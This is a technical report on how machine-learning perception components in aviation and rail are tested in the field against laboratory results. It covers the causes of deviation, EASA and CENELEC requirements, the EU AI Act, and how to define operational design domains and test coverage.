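# Testing AI components under real operating conditions and limiting their deviation from laboratory results, in aviation and rail

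## Laboratory results, field results and why they differ

A machine-learning (ML) component is a part of a technical system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. It may find the runway in an aircraft's camera images, for example, or detect people on the track from a train. Developers first measure its performance under controlled conditions, on stored images, in simulation or on a test bench, to get the laboratory result. The field result is the same measurement made on the real vehicle in its real surroundings. The two results are rarely equal, so before an authority approves the vehicle, somebody has to work out how much they differ and whether the difference is safe.

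### Training, testing and errors

The core of the component is an ML model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (parameters) that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as boxes around the people in the image. The component also includes the software that prepares the input and processes the output. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this whole component an "AI/ML constituent" in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning.

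During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs match the labels people have attached to example images. EASA distinguishes three data sets. The training set determines the parameters. The validation set helps developers choose settings that training does not change, such as the number of layers in a neural network. Developers use the test set only to assess the finished model. They keep it separate because a model can fit its training images very closely, including their accidental details, and still do much worse on new ones.

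A detector can fail to detect a person on the track in time (a miss), or it can report a person who isn't there (a false alarm) and make the train brake unnecessarily. Most detectors attach a confidence score to each output, and engineers set the threshold above which an output counts as a detection. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so laboratory and field results are comparable only at the same threshold.

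Laboratory and field results must also be counted in the same unit. A camera takes many images of one person, and a detector that fails on several of them may still find the person in time. The unit that matters for safety is therefore the encounter, meaning one meeting of the vehicle with one object or runway, however many camera frames it fills. The miss rate is the share of encounters with a real object that the component fails to detect in time. The choice of unit can outweigh every other difference between two scores. *SynRailObs* (2025), which presents a synthetic data set of obstacles on railway tracks, gives two kinds of score. Image by image, the models trained on the data set achieved a mean average precision (mAP) above 50%, a score that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. On 15-second videos, with a majority vote over ten frames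 a second, their accuracy was above 90%. Comparing a laboratory score of the first kind with a field score of the second could make an unchanged component appear to improve by some 40 points.

### Who approves an aircraft or a train

In certification, a public authority confirms that a design meets the safety rules. A new aircraft type needs a type certificate before it may operate, and a change to an existing type needs an approval. EASA grants both in the European Union, and the Federal Aviation Administration grants them in the United States. Each validates the other's certificates under a bilateral agreement, according to EASA's *Aircraft certification*. EASA's *From idea to the sky* explains that the applicant must demonstrate compliance with each requirement by means agreed with EASA beforehand, and that EASA's experts check the demonstration by reviewing documents or witnessing tests.

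Railway vehicles in the EU need an authorisation. According to *Applications for Vehicle (type) Authorisations (VAs)* by the EU Agency for Railways (ERA), ERA grants it for vehicles that will run in more than one member state, while an applicant who needs only one state may choose between ERA and the national safety authority. The authorisation covers a particular network or networks, called the area of use, and extending that area requires a further authorisation.

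### An invented example

A hypothetical example helps distinguish the terms. A camera on the front of a train sends images to an ML component that detects people on the track. The developers test the component on 5,000 encounters in the laboratory, and it misses 100.

| Condition | Encounters | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 4,000 | 40 | 1.0% |
| Night | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% |
| All | 5,000 | 100 | 2.0% |

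The laboratory miss rate is 2.0%. That figure depends on the developers' decision to set one encounter in five at night, and whether that decision was right depends on where and when the train will run.

EASA defines the operational domain (OD) as the set of conditions under which the whole system is meant to work. For the invented train, it might be a regional line at any hour and in any weather short of a storm. The operational design domain (ODD) refines the OD into the conditions for which engineers design and test the ML component, expressed in quantities that matter to a camera, such as light level, sun angle, rain intensity and distance to the person. EASA's definition of the ODD includes the distribution of each quantity as well as its range, so the share of night encounters is part of what the applicant claims about the component. A data set is complete if it sufficiently covers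 the entire ODD, and representative if it holds the conditions in about the proportions of real operation, so the 5,000 encounters could easily be complete but unrepresentative.

The deviation is the field result minus the laboratory result on the same metric, in percentage points. If the invented camera missed 2% of encounters in the laboratory and 3% in the field, its deviation would be +1 point. A positive deviation means worse performance in the field for a miss rate, but better performance for a score such as mAP. The deviation is an observable proxy for the generalisation gap, which is learning theory's term for the difference between the error during development and the error to expect in operation. Nobody can observe that gap before approval, because operation has not yet begun.

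The deviation limit is the largest deviation that the safety assessment tolerates. The assessors fix it before the field test, since a limit chosen afterwards is too easy to fit to the result. In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) applied a rule of this form to the track detector of a driverless regional train. They require the average performance on real and synthetic images to differ by no more than a threshold, which a team of AI, safety and railway experts sets in advance. They give no number and say that no universal one exists. Their rule concerns the absolute difference, so a detector that does far better on real images also fails. That seems right for their purpose, because a large gap in either direction suggests that the synthetic images are a poor substitute for real ones.

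### Causes of deviation

A low score in service does not by itself show that a component has got worse. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026), a survey, found that models often score high on data sets for inspecting track and other infrastructure under controlled conditions, and typically score lower on data sets from rolling stock, which contain operational noise. The two kinds of data set involve different tasks, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of field conditions. The survey concludes that reported gains often depend as much on the data as on the model design. Six causes account for much of the difference between laboratory and field results.

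**A different mix of conditions.** Suppose the invented train runs on a line where half of all encounters happen after dark. If the component still misses 1% of encounters by day and 6% at night, as it did in the laboratory, its overall miss rate would be 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 6% = 3.5%, which is 1.5 points above the laboratory rate. Training tends to create such differences between conditions. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that learning methods reach a low overall error rate by accepting more errors on rare cases, so the error rate rises when those cases become common. Its example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed in a hospital with a very different mix of patients.

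If a field condition is missing from the test set, there is no laboratory result for it that could be reweighted. The test set may contain no images with dust or water droplets on the lens, both of which Schnitzer and colleagues list among the conditions their track detector must withstand. Sometimes the ODD itself omits a condition. If it specifies light and rain but not the glare of a low sun on wet rails, an image full of glare is formally inside the ODD but resembles nothing in the test set. EASA calls such data a novelty. These gaps are likely because data are scarce. In *RailGoerl24*, Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) judged the public data sets of people in railway surroundings insufficient and far behind those for roads. To help, they published 12,205 camera frames, all from one test centre in Görlitz, Germany. Performance can also suffer in conditions that are present in the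 data but rare. The *SynRailObs* detectors performed steadily in normal and rainy scenes but worse in adverse conditions that were scarce among the training backgrounds. *SynRailObs* gives this scarcity as the likely explanation.

A model can perform worse in the field than in the laboratory because its sensors or their mounting have changed. A camera mounted higher on the vehicle shows the same point on the ground at a different distance below the horizon, so a model that learned the old geometry will misplace objects. The best measurements come from road vehicles. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) moved a published detector to a vehicle with five cameras. Its mean average precision (mAP) for vehicles was 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1, even with the correct calibration of the new cameras. Correcting for the geometry and timing of the new sensors, without retraining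 the model, raised the score to 0.420, so most of the failure came from the change of cameras and not from unfamiliar streets. Simulation can separate these two causes more cleanly. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) rendered identical driving scenes through different camera arrangements and still found substantial shifts in performance. The size of the loss depends on the model. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025), detectors lost 19.6% mAP on average after a change of camera set-up, but the most robust design lost only 7.2%.

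**Conversion to the vehicle's computer.** The trained model is converted into an inference model that runs on board, often with 8-bit integers in place of 32-bit numbers to save time and energy. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one 8-bit image classifier on several chips. Pairs of chips with different integer arithmetic disagreed on 35 to 42 of 1,000 images, but overall accuracy stayed the same because the differences cancelled out. The vehicle's computer can therefore match the laboratory's accuracy and still give different answers on individual images. On another chip, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.005 without any error message because the chip's software ignored the scaling factors that came with the model. In *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026), one detector lost 3.24 points on its target computer because the computer handled a single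 operation differently, not because of rounding. The other detectors lost less than 0.4 points in the same number format.

Engineers can check for this cause without moving a vehicle by running the same stored images through the trained model and the converted inference model. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit on how far the two models' outputs may differ. Let *R* be the largest error that the requirement allows and *E* the trained model's largest error on the test data. If the conversion shifts no output by more than *R* − *E*, the inference model also meets the requirement, because its error cannot exceed the trained model's error plus the shift. For example, if the requirement allows an error of 5 pixels in the position of a runway edge and the trained model's largest error is 4.2 pixels, the conversion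 may shift the position by up to 0.8 pixels. If engineers measure the shift by running test images, the guarantee covers only those images.

**Wrong labels.** Laboratory and field results both depend on people having correctly marked the real objects. Suppose annotators overlook a person half hidden behind a signal post. If the component also fails to detect that person, the test doesn't count a miss and the laboratory result looks too good. If the component does detect the person, the test counts a false alarm. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled four standard data sets. They found 60% more objects in KITTI but only 5% more in Cityscapes, both widely used collections of road scenes. Most of the added objects were small, hidden or crowded together, and some lay in regions that the original annotators had deliberately excluded.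 Among clearly recognisable objects at least 40 pixels high, only 2.4% of labels were missing in KITTI. That figure is less reassuring for trains, because they need a long distance to stop and a person far down the track appears small in the image. Better labels changed the detectors' scores considerably but mostly didn't change their ranking. The errors therefore matter less to a developer choosing between two models than to a safety assessment, which relies on the score itself. Automatic checks find only some of the errors. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, 2025) reports that even the best methods missed up to 66% of the label errors for pedestrians in KITTI.

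**Reusing a test set can make a model look better than it is.** Suppose the developers of the invented camera build 20 versions, all with a true miss rate of 2.0%, test each on the same 5,000 encounters and keep the best. Chance alone moves the number of misses about 10 above or below the expected 100. If the versions erred independently, the best of the 20 would show about 82 misses, or 1.6%, and the field test would then show a deviation of roughly +0.4 points that no change in the surroundings had caused. Real versions of one model share many errors, so chance would probably have a smaller effect. In EASA's terms, the developers have used the test set as a validation set. The National Academies recommend that a separate team specify and collect the data for verification, which makes this harder to do by accident.

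These causes can act together and in opposite directions. For example, when the component correctly detects people who were not labelled in the laboratory data, those detections are counted as false alarms. This can inflate the laboratory false alarm rate and offset a real rise on the vehicle, so that the deviation is near zero. A safety assessment therefore cannot rely only on the difference between laboratory and field results.

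### What the safety assessment must answer

The assessment has to establish the conditions under which the laboratory and field results are valid, how large a deviation between them is tolerable, and what evidence would show that the actual deviation stays below that limit. For the invented camera, this includes checking whether one night encounter in five is realistic for the line. The tolerable deviation has to be based on the harm that additional misses would cause, and the evidence has to include enough field encounters to tell a real change from chance. In a paper presented to the heads of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) suggests similar questions for early talks with applicants: where the boundaries of the intended operational domain lie, whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how that evidence connects to the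 safety assessment.

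## What aviation and rail rules require

No rule now in force in aviation or rail sets a numerical limit on how far a field result may fall short of the laboratory result. In aviation, EASA has published guidance and two drafts that deal directly with ML components, and an industry committee is finishing a standard. Rail has general standards for software and for safety-related electronics. The EU's AI Act covers both sectors but applies mainly through each sector's own laws.

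| Document | Status in December 2026 | What it offers in place of a deviation limit |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, not binding | Objectives for data, testing and monitoring; the applicant sets the levels |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed in March 2026 | General specifications for AI assurance |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance; comments closed in August 2026 | The same framework, extended to advanced automation |
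| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft industry standard | Performance thresholds that follow from system requirements |
| EN 50716 | Rail standard in use | Software techniques for each integrity level |
| EN 50129:2026 | Rail standard, approved in March 2026 | Tolerable failure rates per hour |
| EU AI Act | In force; reaches both sectors mainly through their own laws | Metrics and thresholds fixed before testing |

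### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

In EU aviation law, the Basic Regulation, (EU) 2018/1139, and the acts that the European Commission adopts under it are binding. EASA adds detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. EASA agrees in advance to accept an acceptable means of compliance as one way to meet a rule, but an applicant may propose another. A concept paper ranks below all of these. The essay *EASA AI concept paper* quotes EASA's caveat that the paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance".

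Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists visual landing among the uses of machine learning in aviation and gives 6 March 2024 as the date EASA published Issue 2. Issue 2 covers Level 1 systems, which assist a human, and Level 2 systems, which cooperate with a human or act under human oversight. A camera system that outlines the runway on the pilot's display would be Level 1. If it also steered the aircraft while the pilot supervised, it would be Level 2.

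Issue 2 isn't binding, but it is the best available guide to the evidence EASA will ask for. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one demanding requirement, that applicants show their data are representative and their verification leaves no safety gaps within the ODD. Other objectives concern safety margins, converting the model to run on the vehicle's computer, and monitoring in service. EASA doesn't prescribe an acceptable level of performance for any of these. The applicant chooses the metrics and levels and has to document and justify them. Two runway detectors could therefore have different deviation limits and both comply, if each limit follows from the safety assessment of its own aircraft.

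EASA took the first step from guidance to rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Its full title, given in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), lists detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness together with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal contains general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. In September 2026, EASA's rulemaking system still showed the proposal as awaiting responses to comments.

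AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the NPA as the first element of a two-stage proposal. A later proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA intends to amend regulations on pilots' licences, air traffic management and aerodromes, among others, along with all related certification specifications. Until that work is finished, a manufacturer with a runway detector will have to settle much of the detail with EASA case by case.

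The NPA does give applicants a reference point for performance, the current level of safety, which EASA expects the new material to maintain. EASA also wrote in its September paper to the Asia-Pacific authorities that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations. A deviation limit that made landings less safe than they are today would therefore be hard to defend, however well the applicant had documented it. In the same paper, EASA asks for assurance in proportion to the risk and to how far the operation relies on the AI system. A display that the pilot can check against the view from the window would probably need less field evidence than a system that lands the aircraft.

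EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit logic and rules. It also adds Level 3, or advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent, and this change matters more for performance in operation. At the lower levels, a pilot may notice that the runway outline is in the wrong place, and a safety assessment can rely on that to some extent. If nobody is there to notice, the error goes uncorrected unless another system catches it, so the safety argument has to depend more on results from real operation.

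EASA treats assurance as continuing throughout the component's life in both the NPA and Proposed Issue 03. The September paper, which summarises EASA's approach in both documents, includes performance monitoring in AI assurance. It suggests that authorities ask how an applicant will detect and manage worsening performance and data drift (a gradual change in the inputs) after deployment, but gives no numerical limit for how much performance may worsen.

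### The industry standard and the FAA

Aviation authorities often accept industry standards as a means of compliance, and have done so for conventional aircraft software for decades. The equivalent for machine learning will be ARP6983/ED-324, which the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are still writing jointly. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, and lists the supporting information and worked use cases for mid-2027. The target date has slipped since August 2025, when SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave it as June 2026. The committee was then still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot.

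The presentation also explains that the existing standards are not enough because engineers can trace conventional source code back to functional requirements, but not the parameters of a trained model. The draft therefore relies heavily on data and measured performance, on the view that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The thresholds come from requirements on the whole system. They are the closest thing to a deviation limit in any of the aviation documents, because a component whose field result falls below its threshold no longer meets the requirement, whatever its laboratory result was.

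Under the draft, a deployed model counts as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, although a qualified model may have known problems on record. This principle is hard to reconcile with field results, which are estimates with a margin of uncertainty. If a detector's measured miss rate is just under its threshold, the true rate may well be above it, so somebody has to decide in advance how much uncertainty is acceptable in a model that counts as correct.

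The standard's scope may matter more to applicants than its thresholds do. The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled data before deployment and do not change afterwards, and only up to development assurance level C. Aviation assigns these levels, from A (the strictest) to E, by how severe a failure's effects could be: A is for catastrophic failures, B for hazardous ones and C for major ones, such as a significant loss of safety margin. If the hazard assessment results in level A or B, the applicant cannot use the standard. A runway detector that guides an automatic landing on its own could easily fall outside it. Designers might bring the detector back into scope by pairing it with an independent conventional system that prevents its errors from having the worst effects, but then much of the safety argument depends on the other system.

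The FAA has no binding specification for ML components either. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a paper on certifying neural networks, cites the FAA's July 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, which is a work plan, not a set of requirements. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), evaluated current verification and validation methods and recommended new AI-specific standards and certification processes. Its research ended in September 2024, so it does not cover the latest drafts, which are not yet in force.

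Differences between the two authorities' requirements would be expensive for manufacturers, since most want to sell the same aircraft on both sides of the Atlantic. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, discusses uses that include perception in poor visibility, which conventional engineering cannot readily handle. Laboratory images are likely to be a poor guide to field performance in these conditions, so an applicant would especially want both authorities to accept the same field evidence. ARP6983/ED-324 is the most likely way to achieve this, because authorities on both sides have contributed to it.

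### Rail standards

CENELEC, the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization, publishes the European rail standards for this kind of equipment. Its standard for software development, EN 50716:2023, sorts software by how much safety depends on it, from Basic Integrity at the bottom through safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4. Table A.3 of the standard lists techniques for designing software architecture and grades each one at every level. AI and machine learning have a dash at Basic Integrity, meaning no recommendation for or against, and are "not recommended" at SIL 1 to 4. A project may still use them at those levels if it justifies the choice.

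A detector that must stop a driverless train when a person is on the track would normally need one of those four levels, so the standard advises against the main technology in the applicant's product.

CENELEC is amending EN 50716, but the draft amendment, prA1, introduces no new technical requirements. The draft, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), went out to national committees in April with a deadline of 26 June. It adds notes and informative guidance, much of it on AI tools that help engineers develop software. According to the Estonian standards body's page on the draft, EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026), standards for verifying and validating AI in safety-critical fields such as rail are still at an early stage, which makes it hard to adopt less restrictive provisions now. The amendment is also meant to clarify that Table A.3 is primarily about the architecture of safety-related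 functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. The standard may therefore be easier to satisfy when engineers use AI to help write a train's software than when they install AI on the train to watch the track.

EN 50129 covers safety-related electronic systems for railway signalling. CENELEC members approved a new edition in March 2026, and CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026) gives 14 May as its publication date. The scope is unchanged from the 2018 edition. Whether the standard covers an obstacle detector depends on how the project divides the train's functions, but there is a strong case that it covers one that feeds the automatic train control system.

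Three parts of EN 50129 are useful for comparing laboratory and field results. The standard requires a safety case, a structured document that sets out the evidence that a system is safe. It provides for safety qualification tests, which resemble field tests because they take place under operational conditions. It also has a clause on monitoring performance after acceptance. None of these parts was written for systems with learned behaviour, and the qualification tests do not include a comparison with an earlier laboratory score.

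EN 50129 assigns each safety integrity level (SIL) a range of tolerable rates of dangerous failures, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour at SIL 1 down to 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ per hour at SIL 4. These rates apply to a whole function and are measured per hour, whereas a miss rate is measured per encounter. To convert between the two, an applicant needs to know how often the train meets an object and what else might prevent a collision.

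### What the missing rail standard means for an applicant

Once the EU has cited a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a product that conforms to it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, which makes the applicant's task relatively simple. No such AI-specific standard exists for ML components on trains, so the applicant has to argue from the general rules, above all Regulation (EU) No 402/2013 on risk assessment, and persuade an independent assessor.

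The applicant then has to justify each choice in the comparison separately. For the invented camera, these choices are the metric, the share of night encounters, the deviation limit and the number of field encounters, and no official text supports any of them. An assessor could reject one of them after the field test, when repeating the test would be slow and expensive, so it is sensible to agree on all of them in writing beforehand. Schnitzer and colleagues propose one way of doing this, which is to have an expert team set the threshold of their track detector, though the team's authority comes only from its members.

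The lack of a standard also has some advantages. According to EVS's page, the amendment is restrained so that developers keep flexibility. A standard written too early might have required the use of a poor metric for a decade. An applicant can also use EASA's objectives as a checklist, although a rail assessor does not have to accept them.

Neither sector's rules specify how much deviation is acceptable. If an aviation applicant never compares the test data with the ODD, EASA can cite a specific objective that the applicant has not met. If a rail applicant does the same, the assessor has to recognise the problem without such an objective and explain why it undermines the safety case. EASA's approach therefore seems better at catching omissions, but no better at catching a limit that is carefully documented but too generous, because that still takes an expert who can judge the figure.

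### How the AI Act reaches both sectors

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include many safety components of regulated products. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. Article 15 requires the systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must declare in the instructions for use. The Act leaves the figures to providers, but setting a deviation limit before the field test fits the intent of Article 9 well.

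These articles do not apply directly to aircraft or trains. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act applies directly to products under the laws in Section A, such as medical devices. Only a few of its provisions apply directly to products under the laws in Section B, which include the aviation Basic Regulation and the railway interoperability directive, (EU) 2016/797. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms this limit in its new wording of Article 2. Article 108 obliges the Commission to take the Act's substantive requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules, without interfering with the existing certification system, and Article 106 does the same for rail. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to the aviation obligation. Rail has no equivalent proposal so far.

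According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It also moved the start of the high-risk requirements for products under Annex I to 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act had planned. These requirements reach aviation and rail only through sector law, so an ML component on a train will have to meet Article 9 when the Commission has written corresponding requirements into the railway rules, not automatically in August 2028. The Omnibus requires the Commission to have such rules apply to machinery by 2 August 2028, but for Section B in general its recitals provide for them only "in due course".

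Another amendment changes the definition of a safety component, which now covers components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or non-safety user assistance do not qualify. A detector that brakes a driverless train plainly qualifies. A display that only assists the pilot by outlining the runway is a less clear case, and much would depend on whether a wrong outline at low altitude could endanger the aircraft.

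Of the changes, a new Article 60a affects field tests most immediately. It allows member states to permit real-world testing of high-risk systems under Section B, so that developers can check them against the Act's requirements before those requirements reach sector law. A state that does so must first adopt a framework with detailed conditions and notify the Commission. The tests must still comply with aviation or rail law, so a developer trying the invented camera on a working line must also meet the ordinary railway rules for test runs.

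## Choosing the test conditions and recording the reasons

The hypothetical train camera's laboratory miss rate of 2.0% depends on the developers' decision to set one encounter in five at night. If they had set one in ten at night, the same component would have had a miss rate of 1.5%. An assessor therefore needs to be able to check how the developers chose the conditions.

EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 2 of the concept paper) divides this work into numbered objectives. Little in them is specific to aircraft, so they can also guide the work on the train camera.

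### From the operational domain to the ODD

Under Objective DA-03, the applicant defines the parameters of the ODD and traces them back to the OD where possible. EASA does not prescribe a format for either. Werner, Christensen and colleagues propose a format developed at the German Aerospace Center in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). They first describe who uses the system and for what, including step-by-step scenarios, some of which take the system outside its intended conditions. From these scenarios they collect the attributes that could matter and sort them into scenery (fixed things, such as platforms), environment (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as people, other vehicles and the system's own movement).

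Each attribute then gets a row in a table, with its values, its unit and a qualifier, "included" or "excluded". The format comes from ISO 34503, a standard for automated road vehicles. An applicant who includes a value claims that the system works under it in combination with every other included value. If the train's table includes fog in one row and night in another, the applicant has claimed that the train can run on foggy nights. Excluding a value means that the system must not operate under it, or must switch off. If an attribute such as insects on the lens isn't in the table, even because the applicant forgot it, the assumption is that it has no effect, and the developers have to validate that assumption.

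To get from the OD to the ODD, Werner and colleagues break the system down into functions and identify those that the ML component performs. They keep the OD attributes that matter to these functions and add parameters that come from other parts of the system. For a camera, EASA gives brightness, contrast and blur from vibration as examples. The ODD table has two extra columns, one for the distribution of each parameter and one for the sensor that supplies it. Some parameters have no sensor of their own, such as weather, which may be visible in an image but which the developers have to note when they collect the data.

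The ODD's ranges can differ from those of the OD. EASA allows a narrower range where the model performs well enough only in part of the OD, and exceptionally a wider one, because training on harsher conditions can improve performance. Suppose the train's OD includes fog with visibility down to 50 m, but the camera's ODD stops at 150 m. When visibility is between 50 m and 150 m, the train has to rely on something else, such as a much lower speed or a human driver. One parameter's range can also depend on another's. On a curve, for instance, the camera cannot see a person as far away as on straight track.

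Under objective DA-07, experts in both the component and the surrounding system review the parameters, ranges and dependencies. This review is still needed when the German method is used. Werner and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft collision-avoidance system and obtained a more detailed ODD than earlier work on the same use, but a more detailed ODD can still be incomplete. Collision avoidance is also a relatively easy case because its inputs are a few numbers, whereas camera images contain many things that no table can list.

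### Dividing the ODD into cells

The developers of the train camera choose five parameters. They divide each into a few values and estimate what share of real encounters will have each value.

| Parameter | Values and expected share of encounters | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Day 75%, low sun ahead 5%, night 20% | 3 |
| Weather | Dry 80%, rain 14%, snow 4%, fog 2% | 4 |
| Distance at which the person comes into view | Under 200 m 30%, 200–400 m 45%, over 400 m 25% | 3 |
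| Person | Upright 85%, crouching or lying 5%, partly hidden 10% | 3 |
| Track | Straight 50%, curve 30%, station 20% | 3 |

A cell combines one value from each of the five factors, such as a person lying on a curve at night in the rain, 200–400 m away. There are 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 cells. Some cannot occur on this line because fog rules out both glare from a low sun and a view beyond 400 m, and no curve allows a view beyond 400 m. Removing these leaves 252 cells.

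Cell width is a matter of judgement. Almost any data set will fill all the cells if they are very wide, but none will if they are very narrow. It makes sense to put the boundaries where the camera's performance is likely to change, for example at the distance where a person becomes only a few pixels tall.

The expected shares are harder to get right than the cells because they have to describe encounters rather than hours of operation. A train may spend 20% of its running time in darkness but encounter 40% of its trespassers then, for example because people take a short cut home across the line. The timetable gives the first figure, but the second has to come from incident reports, which may be few and vague. In aviation, EASA also calls obtaining reliable information about real distributions one of the major difficulties in assessing completeness.

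### How many encounters each condition needs

If the developers spread 5,000 encounters evenly over the 252 cells, each cell would get about 20. That is enough to show that they tested the condition, but not to measure performance in it. A component with a true miss rate of 6% would have no misses in 20 encounters 29% of the time (0.94²⁰), so a perfect score in one cell is weak evidence of a low miss rate.

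Covering pairs of values is more manageable than covering every cell. Under Objective LM-16, the applicant confirms that the evaluation of the trained model covers all pairs of ODD parameters, and IMP-12 extends this to the complete ML component. The five parameters form ten pairs, such as light with weather, which give 102 pairs of values, or 99 without the three impossible ones. The number of pairs also grows more slowly than the number of cells as the ODD gets more detailed. A sixth parameter with three values would triple the cells from 324 to 972 but raise the pairs of values only from 102 to 150.

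EASA gives no minimum number of encounters per pair. Each encounter covers ten pairs at once, so fewer than 20 well-chosen encounters could cover all 99, and an applicant could claim full pair coverage with almost no evidence. The developers of the train camera set a minimum of 50 encounters for each pair. With a true miss rate of 6%, the chance of seeing no miss in 50 encounters is only 4.5%, so a serious weakness would probably show.

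Random collection would not reach this minimum. If 2% of encounters happen in fog and 5% involve someone crouching or lying down, and the two are unrelated, about 5 of 5,000 encounters will include both. The developers have to stage another 45. They would do better to set a higher minimum where a miss would cause more harm or where early versions of the model performed poorly.

Pair coverage can also miss a problem that appears only when three conditions coincide. The test set may contain people standing in the rain at night, people lying on dry track at night and people lying in the rain by day. This set covers all three pairs, but nobody has tested whether the camera detects a person lying in the rain at night. The safety experts should name the dangerous combinations of this kind so that the developers can treat each as a condition with its own minimum.

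### Collecting the data and keeping the test set separate

Objective DA-04 requires the applicant to record the requirements for the data before collection starts. These cover the data's origin, accuracy, resolution and labelling, how complete and representative the data must be, and how independent the training, validation and test sets must be of one another. For the train, one requirement might be that every encounter has a recorded time, place, weather reading and camera model, because nobody could later assign the encounter to a cell without these details.

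Completeness and representativeness conflict during collection, because rare conditions need more encounters than their share of real operation would provide. EASA lists several sampling methods, including simple random sampling, which keeps the proportions, and stratified sampling, which draws separately from each group. The developers of the train camera could collect most encounters at random and then stage more until every pair reaches its minimum. The staged encounters distort the mix, so the assessor later has to weight the results to match the expected shares.

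For safety-related applications, EASA expects the test set to share no data point with the training or validation set, though applicants may relax this for less critical uses. This rule alone is too weak for video, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are different data points but nearly the same picture. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the model is tested on nearly the same picture it was trained on. The developers should therefore assign whole encounters, and preferably whole days or stretches of line, to a single set. EASA also notes that developers who change the data or the training after a poor test result may need a new test set.

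The test set should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate. EASA's example is data at or beyond the limits of an aircraft's flight envelope, where collecting real data would be dangerous. A similar case on the railway is a child running in front of a moving train. Real data matters even more when the laboratory result is the baseline for a field test. If developers train and test a model on a simulator that draws rain wrongly, the model may do well on rain that doesn't resemble real rain. The deviation between laboratory and field results will then include the simulator's error as well as the effect of the real vehicle. EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate a more detailed computer model, because data from the detailed model can serve as the reference.

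### Checking completeness and representativeness

Objective DM-07 covers the checks on the finished data sets. EASA suggests counting the data points in each cell as one way to check completeness. For the train camera, this means listing the empty cells and the pairs with fewer than 50 encounters. The developers can then collect more data, remove the condition from the ODD or explain why the gap is acceptable.

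EASA mentions standard statistical tests for representativeness, which compare the data with the expected distribution. The chi-square test suits parameters with a few separate values. For each value, the assessor squares the difference between the actual and expected number of encounters and divides it by the expected number. The assessor then adds up the results. With only two values, such as night and not night, the sum exceeds 3.84 by chance in about 5% of representative sets, so a higher sum suggests that the proportions are wrong.

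The outcome of the test depends on the size of the data set. If the randomly collected part of the train's data has 5,000 encounters and the expected night share is 20%, 1,000 encounters should be at night. If 1,060 are, the sum is 60²/1,000 + 60²/4,000 = 4.5 and the set fails, although the extra night encounters would raise the measured miss rate only from 2.00% to 2.06%. A set of 50 encounters with 15 at night instead of the expected 10 has a sum of 5²/10 + 5²/40 = 3.1 and passes, although its mix would raise the expected miss rate to 2.5%. The applicant should therefore also state how far an error in the mix could shift the result, because that is the figure that matters for safety.

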